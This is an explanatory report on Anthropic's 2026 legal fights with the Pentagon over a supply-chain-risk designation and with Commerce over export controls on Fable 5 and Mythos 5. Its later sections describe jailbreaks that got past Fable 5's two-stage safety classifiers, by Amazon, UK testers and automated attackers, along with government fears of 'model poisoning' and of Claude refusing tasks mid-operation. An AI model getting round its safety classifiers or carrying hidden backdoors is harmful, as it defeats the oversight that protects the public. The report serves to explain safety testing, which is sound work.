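Anthropic lost one claim, that the President violated the separation of powers because no statute or constitutional provision let him order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin ruled that the company had mentioned some procurement statutes only in passing, and that a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. The loss had little practical effect, because she found the order retaliatory and blocked agencies from carrying it out. But her ruling leaves open whether a president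 could impose the same ban for a lawful reason. She also ruled for a few agencies that had done nothing against Anthropic, and rejected one of the claims against others that had taken only interim steps.

### How the D.C. Circuit majority read "supply chain risk"

FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk is longer than section 3252's. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data out of it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works or is used. Anthropic argued that Congress was describing hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company with no foreign ties.

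Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, used the dictionary meanings of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"), according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Under those definitions, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that a supplier will control its product's design in a way that blocks some use of it. Anthropic does this openly when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

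The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the four verbs in its list, which suggests that it chose not to require bad intent for the others. It also wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary". But sabotage is hostile by nature, and the word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is something of the same kind. If "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a design, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage.

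Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Relying on the same rules of interpretation and on the law's history, she concluded that FASCSA was about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also warned that the majority would treat manipulation of a product as certain, and not merely possible, whenever the supplier is able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A drone maker whose software prevents takeoff near an airport could meet that definition. An agency would still have to find that excluding the drone was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but those limits are weak if judges mostly accept the agency's word that it has met them.

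Henderson's objection is now central to the argument for a rehearing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind supports a narrower reading. CCIA warns that agencies could now use the statute to force suppliers to accept contract terms. Its members sell technology to the government and would benefit from a narrow reading, but the concern follows directly from the majority's definition.

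### What the majority deferred to

The majority had adopted the broad definition, so it needed only a reasonable basis for thinking that Claude might fail to perform. It found "ample support" in Claude's past refusals of government tasks and in the dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

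He held that judges owe the Pentagon more deference when it assesses national security. The majority accepted that there were risks on both sides, but left it to the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two judges had hinted at this view at the May hearing, when they suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

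Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on security. Joel Thayer of AFPI, who backed the government in the appeal and criticised her ruling, still agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. The courts differed over what the government had to predict. Under section 3252, Lin looked for reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and found none. Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, the Pentagon only had to predict that Claude's known restrictions might get in the way, which is much easier to support.

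### How the majority answered the constitutional claims

The majority agreed with Lin on much of the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and that the exclusion plainly harmed the company. But Anthropic also had to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, and he found no causal connection. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

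Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million award in July 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Amodei gave his final refusal. Katsas called Hegseth's post "pungent" but wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether a government action is lawful. He also thought the post was mainly about access to Claude. Hegseth had demanded use of the model for every lawful purpose and had objected to a company holding a veto over military operations.

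The Pentagon's earlier friendliness is good evidence that it could tolerate Anthropic's opinions. But Michael complained in his memo about a public quarrel with officials, and press coverage of the dispute began only in January and February. The earlier friendliness is therefore weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would react to being publicly criticised by name.

The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly after the decision and then giving it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The Pentagon had relied on FASCSA's exception for urgent cases. Anthropic had pointed out that, despite the claimed urgency, the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from doing so. The company asked the Pentagon to reconsider. On 4 June, three months after the designation took effect, it told the court that it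 had received the Pentagon's answer.

Henderson did not rule on the constitutional question of retaliation because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. Only three of the four judges who have decided the two cases have given an opinion on the government's motive.

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude after delivery?

Michael's memo rested mainly on the technical claim that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. In a sworn statement on 17 March, he called such interference "reasonably likely". In his next statement, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updated models.

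Two Anthropic executives said under oath that the company could not do what Michael feared. According to Lin's summary of their evidence, Anthropic hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. After that, the model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or switch it off. Anthropic also cannot patch a model the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

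Those executives work for one side of the case, but the government offered no evidence against their account. The Pentagon and its contractors run the systems in question, so they were well placed to expose a false account. The government was also auditing its existing Anthropic software for signs of tampering and did not claim to have found any. Its lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". On this evidence, Anthropic could not alter or disable a model that the Pentagon had already installed.

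The government fell back on the risk that Anthropic might build hidden flaws into a future model, which its lawyers called "model poisoning". This worry has some basis, because tests show only how a model responds to the prompts testers think of, and cannot rule out bad behaviour triggered by some unusual input. But the government conceded that the same risk applies equally to other labs' models. The Pentagon could also have protected itself by keeping the version it had already tested, which would have given it time to hear from Anthropic before acting.

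The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with what Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. A model can refuse an order in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening. The D.C. Circuit recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the court that training makes Claude follow broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A commander cannot always predict how a model will apply such principles to a new situation.

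There is better evidence for this risk than for remote interference, because Claude has refused government requests. The size of the risk to the Pentagon is much less certain, because the best-documented refusals came from the commercial model and the Pentagon tested its own version before use. Anthropic also said, and no one disputed, that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Other labs also train their models to refuse some tasks, so the majority's concern would apply at least partly to them.

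### Where the rulings conflict

| Issue | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term | Yes |
| Whether the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic later | No, because it showed no urgency | Yes, with prompt notice and a fair chance to reply | Largely, though under different statutes |
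| What a supply-chain risk is | A covert, hostile act by an adversary (section 3252) | Control that blocks a use of the product, whatever the motive (FASCSA) | No |
| What the danger from Claude was | No basis for suspecting sabotage | Built-in restrictions might stop it working | No |
| Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Unlawful | Not part of the case | No |

The two readings of "supply chain risk" can both be right, because Congress worded the two statutes differently. One covers adversaries who subvert systems and the other covers any person who manipulates them, so a company can fall under the second without falling under the first. The rulings also do not conflict on the facts about Claude, because Lin found no reason to think that Anthropic would tamper with its model and the majority did not need to find that it would.

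The two courts did disagree about motive, but they also applied somewhat different tests. Lin, in San Francisco, needed to find only that speech was a substantial factor, after which the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. The majority in Washington required Anthropic to prove that speech had caused the exclusion. Uncertainty about the motive therefore hurt the government in the first case and Anthropic in the second. There was plenty of uncertainty, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement on 26 February, so the timing of the punishment cannot show which of the two provoked it, and Michael's memo cites both the refusal and the criticism.

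The courts also judged different measures. A contract dispute cannot easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, or why the housing finance agency had to give it up. Lin's explanation fits those measures better. The majority considered only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a customer that cannot agree on terms with a supplier usually stops using that supplier. Even in that case, the Pentagon could have let the contract end without declaring the company a security risk. Lin gave weight to that alternative and noted that ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to handle risky subcontractors.

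The four judges split evenly on the scope of the two statutes. Lin and Henderson thought Congress was concerned with hostile and deceptive conduct, while Katsas and Rao thought FASCSA reached further. The split does not simply follow party lines, since President Biden appointed Lin and the first President Bush appointed Henderson.

### Where the cases stand

Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, while the full D.C. Circuit can reconsider its three-judge panel's decision. The Supreme Court could review either case after that.

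The FASCSA designation remains in force, and as of 20 November Morse was still treating Anthropic's rehearing request as undecided. If the full court grants the request, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders the case. The designation would still continue unless the judges also suspended it.

Lin's August judgment struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had appealed against her March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. The two sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against the August judgment.

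For now, the FASCSA designation alone lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, despite Anthropic's victory over section 3252. Lin's judgment matters mainly outside the Pentagon. Civilian agencies can use Claude again if they choose, and military contractors can buy it for non-military work.

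## Why did the US government cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Officials attributed the department's order to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic's reaction to it, but the legal reason given in the department's letter was different.

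The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the executive order in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. Agencies would design classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

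Section 3(c) of the order prevents agencies from treating this plan as authority for a mandatory licence. But another clause preserves any powers they have under other laws, so Commerce could still use export controls.

Anthropic released its models on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline. But several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had made clear to the company that this release would be the order's first test case.

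### From the release to the shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. The company had been sharing Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that Glasswing began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. The administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. *The Washington Post* reported that the episode damaged trust, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls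 even before Fable 5 came out.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block hacking requests and pass them to an older model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

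The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs'.

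It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reported that those companies had found a way around the safeguards too, but Anthropic understood that only one potential jailbreak had reached the government.

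On Friday officials asked Anthropic to take the models down. The company argued that the jailbreak was minor and kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline around the world.

### Two accounts of Friday's calls

The two sides describe the hours before the letter very differently.

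| Subject | Officials and people close to the government | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact on 12 June | Hours of talks early in the day | A call at 1 p.m. giving the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| What officials explained | They asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | They mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details |
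| Anthropic's response | It brushed off the concerns, and Amodei refused the request | It never refused to fix a problem |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Reason for the order | A reluctant last resort after the company's "recklessness" | A "misunderstanding" over a narrow jailbreak |

Few of these claims come from named sources. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, gave the government's version on X and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic published its position in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of the others come from anonymous officials or people close to the company, all of whom had reason to blame the other side.

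Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic thought the problem was small. An official could easily take Anthropic's view of the problem as a refusal, while the company believed it was still waiting for an explanation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. But Anthropic could hardly have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, because the repair that later satisfied the government was a newly trained classifier. In practice, the company could only have paused access that afternoon.

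The timing is harder to reconcile. Anthropic had most of a working day to respond if officials spent hours on the phone early on Friday, but an hour and a half before the deadline if the first call came at 1 p.m. Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours after that deadline, and Amodei used the extra time to tell officials that other models could produce the same results. According to Politico, Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

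Officials may also have hurried because they suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor reported the suspicion but could not determine what evidence supported it. According to Nolan, an Anthropic spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's "is informed" letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply.

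Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Green-card holders in the United States could therefore have kept using the models, but a French student in Boston or some of Anthropic's own engineers could not. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and the order took effect at once, so the company suspended access for everyone.

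Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American companies that could vouch for their staff, but a complete shutdown was the safest way to comply because the company had only hours to act and faced possible criminal penalties.

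In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no supporting facts and did not mention the jailbreak. The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order, because it affected Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and restricted it to chosen partners. Officials who feared that Mythos 5 would reach foreign intelligence services were more likely worried about its abilities and who had access to it, the subjects of the reported argument over Glasswing.

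### The legal objections

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The official text at GovInfo allows Commerce to impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

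That subsection, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires an interagency process that allows for public comment and includes the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global reported. He argued that "is informed" letters do not need one, but that does not explain how the two models became identified technology, unless an earlier process had already covered them.

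The second provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers only military-intelligence use in listed countries. The BIS text lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further country groups. Lutnick applied the provision worldwide. The risk of diversion could justify some of that breadth, because a Chinese agency might well use an account opened in a third country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". According to Just Security, BIS normally sends such letters about particular counterparties, such as Chinese chip buyers.

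Critics also doubt that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on a server. Under the deemed-export rule, a transfer inside the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS's older opinions on cloud software also support the critics' view, as does the remote-access bill, which the House passed in January.

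Commerce could reply that access leads to copying. In a technique called distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

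Anthropic might also have relied on § 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software from the export rules. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce could object that Anthropic never published the model, since nobody could download it. But that objection would weaken Commerce's own theory, because it is difficult to say that Anthropic exports a model to users who never receive it. If they do receive it, Anthropic had arguably published it already. The exemption would have helped much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

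Congress also declared a policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary" and only after full consideration of their economic impact, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Statement of policy*. A global shutdown arranged in an afternoon fits that policy poorly. But a company would struggle to enforce the policy in court, because export decisions are exempt from the usual review for arbitrariness.

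Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought it was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Lutnick's next letter makes it less likely that Commerce intended that narrow reading, because he gave certain partners permission to "access" Mythos 5 by lifting the licence requirement for exports to them.

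Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects from government restriction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

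### The case for the government's authority

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order, unlike the Pentagon's designation, had an "at least facially plausible" legal framework. He wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not consider its exact wording. His analysis is still the best starting point for a defence of the order.

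In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods. The model weights fit the intangible category best. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles them receives the technology itself, and even the critics accept that this probably counts as a release. Commerce could therefore make a good case for requiring licences for some of Anthropic's staff. That requirement would not affect ordinary users, though, and it might exclude researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

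To apply the export rules to ordinary users, Commerce could argue that the model's answers are technology, which the rules define to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Some hacking tools are controlled, and working attack code that a model sends to someone abroad leaves the country in the ordinary sense. Officials cannot inspect every answer beforehand, so they might be justified in restricting the whole model as a precaution if its filters are unreliable. This argument is more persuasive for Mythos 5, which has lighter safeguards, than for Fable 5, where it depends on how badly the safeguards had failed.

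This has two problems. First, Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone build. Second, answers that a model has not yet written look like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. Commerce could probably have defended a narrower order covering the weights and specified kinds of attack code. The existing rules offer much less support for a ban on every use by every foreigner, including help with an essay.

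### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Gizmodo reported that Trump also refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

Negotiations improved after Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became the company's representative and met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks said the change reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026)). On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The clearance covered organisations listed in an annex,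 their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)). On the same day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lutnick cited "significant progress" without explaining it, and kept Fable 5 restricted. He first cleared Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but only for users the government had approved.

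On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by them (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had by then trained a classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence either, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have access.

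In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also supply its threat reports before publication and join the government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order created.
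- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other labs towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so they are not all concessions. None includes a deadline or a figure, or gives officials the power to stop a release. Lutnick described the commitments more broadly, writing on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. If "releases" means that officials will have a say in when a model comes out, Anthropic accepted more than its own list suggests.

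### What Congress asked

In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members also asked him to account for this particular order. Several of their 12 questions concerned the disputed facts, including when and through what channel officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether they asked the company to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and whether it had seen the evidence. The members also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the criteria for lifting the restriction and the name of the person who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, but Commerce does not appear to have published one.

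Kessler's testimony in July comes closest to explaining the order. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about Jassy's contact with the White House, he would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of what could go wrong if the model spread, and said that officials assess frontier models independently.

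Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Lutnick's letter arrived late on Friday afternoon. If the order followed from an independent evaluation, officials either completed it in about a day or had done much of it earlier. An earlier evaluation would fit reports that the NSA was already pressing for export controls, but it would be harder to explain why the government, by Anthropic's account, did not object when the company released the models on 9 June. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the body Kessler pointed to for technical analysis, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

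## Was the flaw in Fable 5 serious enough to justify a shutdown?

Officials and Anthropic agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard in Fable 5, but they disagree about the result. Officials told reporters that the researchers gained access to the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the model did routine defensive work that weaker models also do. The public evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from the company itself.

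### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

How much a bypass matters therefore depends on how far Mythos 5 outperforms Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with the models, includes several comparisons. In one test, the models were given known crashes in part of the Firefox browser and had to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The scores were much closer, at 83.8% and 78.1%, when the task was to reproduce a known vulnerability from a short description.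 When the models had to search open-source software without hints, Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

If a bypass only let people find simple flaws, it would therefore add little to what Opus 4.8 already offered, but it could add a great deal if it let them write exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested early versions of Mythos 5. It judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them, and ranked it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks. But Mythos models did not lead on every measure. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, cites figures from the same institute in which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos 69% on expert vulnerability tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

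Fable 5's classifiers work in two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags suspicious conversations. A separate language model then reviews each flagged conversation, along with the probe's result, to determine whether to block it.

The classifiers often cannot distinguish attackers from defenders, because both may make the same request. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, including ransomware, exploit writing and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. They should allow ordinary debugging. Requests to find flaws that other models can already find fall in between, and Anthropic blocks a large share of them as a precaution.

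Anthropic calls this deliberate over-blocking a safety margin, because someone can get past the classifiers and still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which inconvenienced some users. An IBM security researcher complained that the model refused even to read a blog post, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*.

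### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic said that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of an outside contest. It said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable.

The 1,000 hours are weaker evidence than they sound, because contestants spent them making about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Only a smaller private contest tested Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Contestants also could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, as real attackers could. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier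 method and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards much like Fable 5's.

The UK institute had the most worrying result. It tested the launch version of the safeguards, and within a few hours its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps by itself. They were still trying to get it to complete a long attack reliably when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that it had worked quickly and with new methods, so the time it took did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models. Anthropic disclosed the result at launch and described it as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

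This was a more serious warning than Amazon's, judging by the public descriptions, because the British testers got help with exploitation, which the classifiers are supposed to block. But it did not show that Fable 5 was worse protected than its rivals. The institute had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Fable 5 arguably needed better protection than GPT-5.5, since its underlying model was better at writing exploits.

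### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon would not discuss its findings publicly. The fullest outside account is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

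According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, but they got similar help another way and, after several manual steps, had scripts for testing whether repairs worked.

The researchers got help that Fable 5 had refused to give, so this was a bypass, and Anthropic itself calls it one. Moussouris denies that it was, because defenders do such work every day. She is more convincing when she argues that the result did little harm.

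Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its 12 June statement described the vulnerabilities as minor and "previously known", which does not fit the planted ones. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had written code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw. The company called all of this routine defensive work within the safety margin. But exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of things to block, so the safeguards seem to have failed, at least in a small way, at their main purpose.

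How serious the flaw was depends on how a "proof of concept" like this one can be used. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that one can give attackers a blueprint but also helps defenders understand what they have to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. But Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so it could do the same if its safeguards failed.

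### Did the bypass unlock Mythos 5's abilities?

Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the "full cyber abilities" of Mythos 5, the stronger model. Trump adviser David Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If the bypass did open Mythos 5's full abilities to the public, these officials had good reason to be alarmed.

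No one has publicly supported that claim with test results. The part about the five other companies is especially doubtful, because Axios reported that they had called officials, not that they had tested the model. Stamos said that even Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could search something as large as the Linux kernel for all its security bugs. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* found that outside research since the release had not reached the model's dangerous hacking abilities, though the article relied partly on Moussouris.

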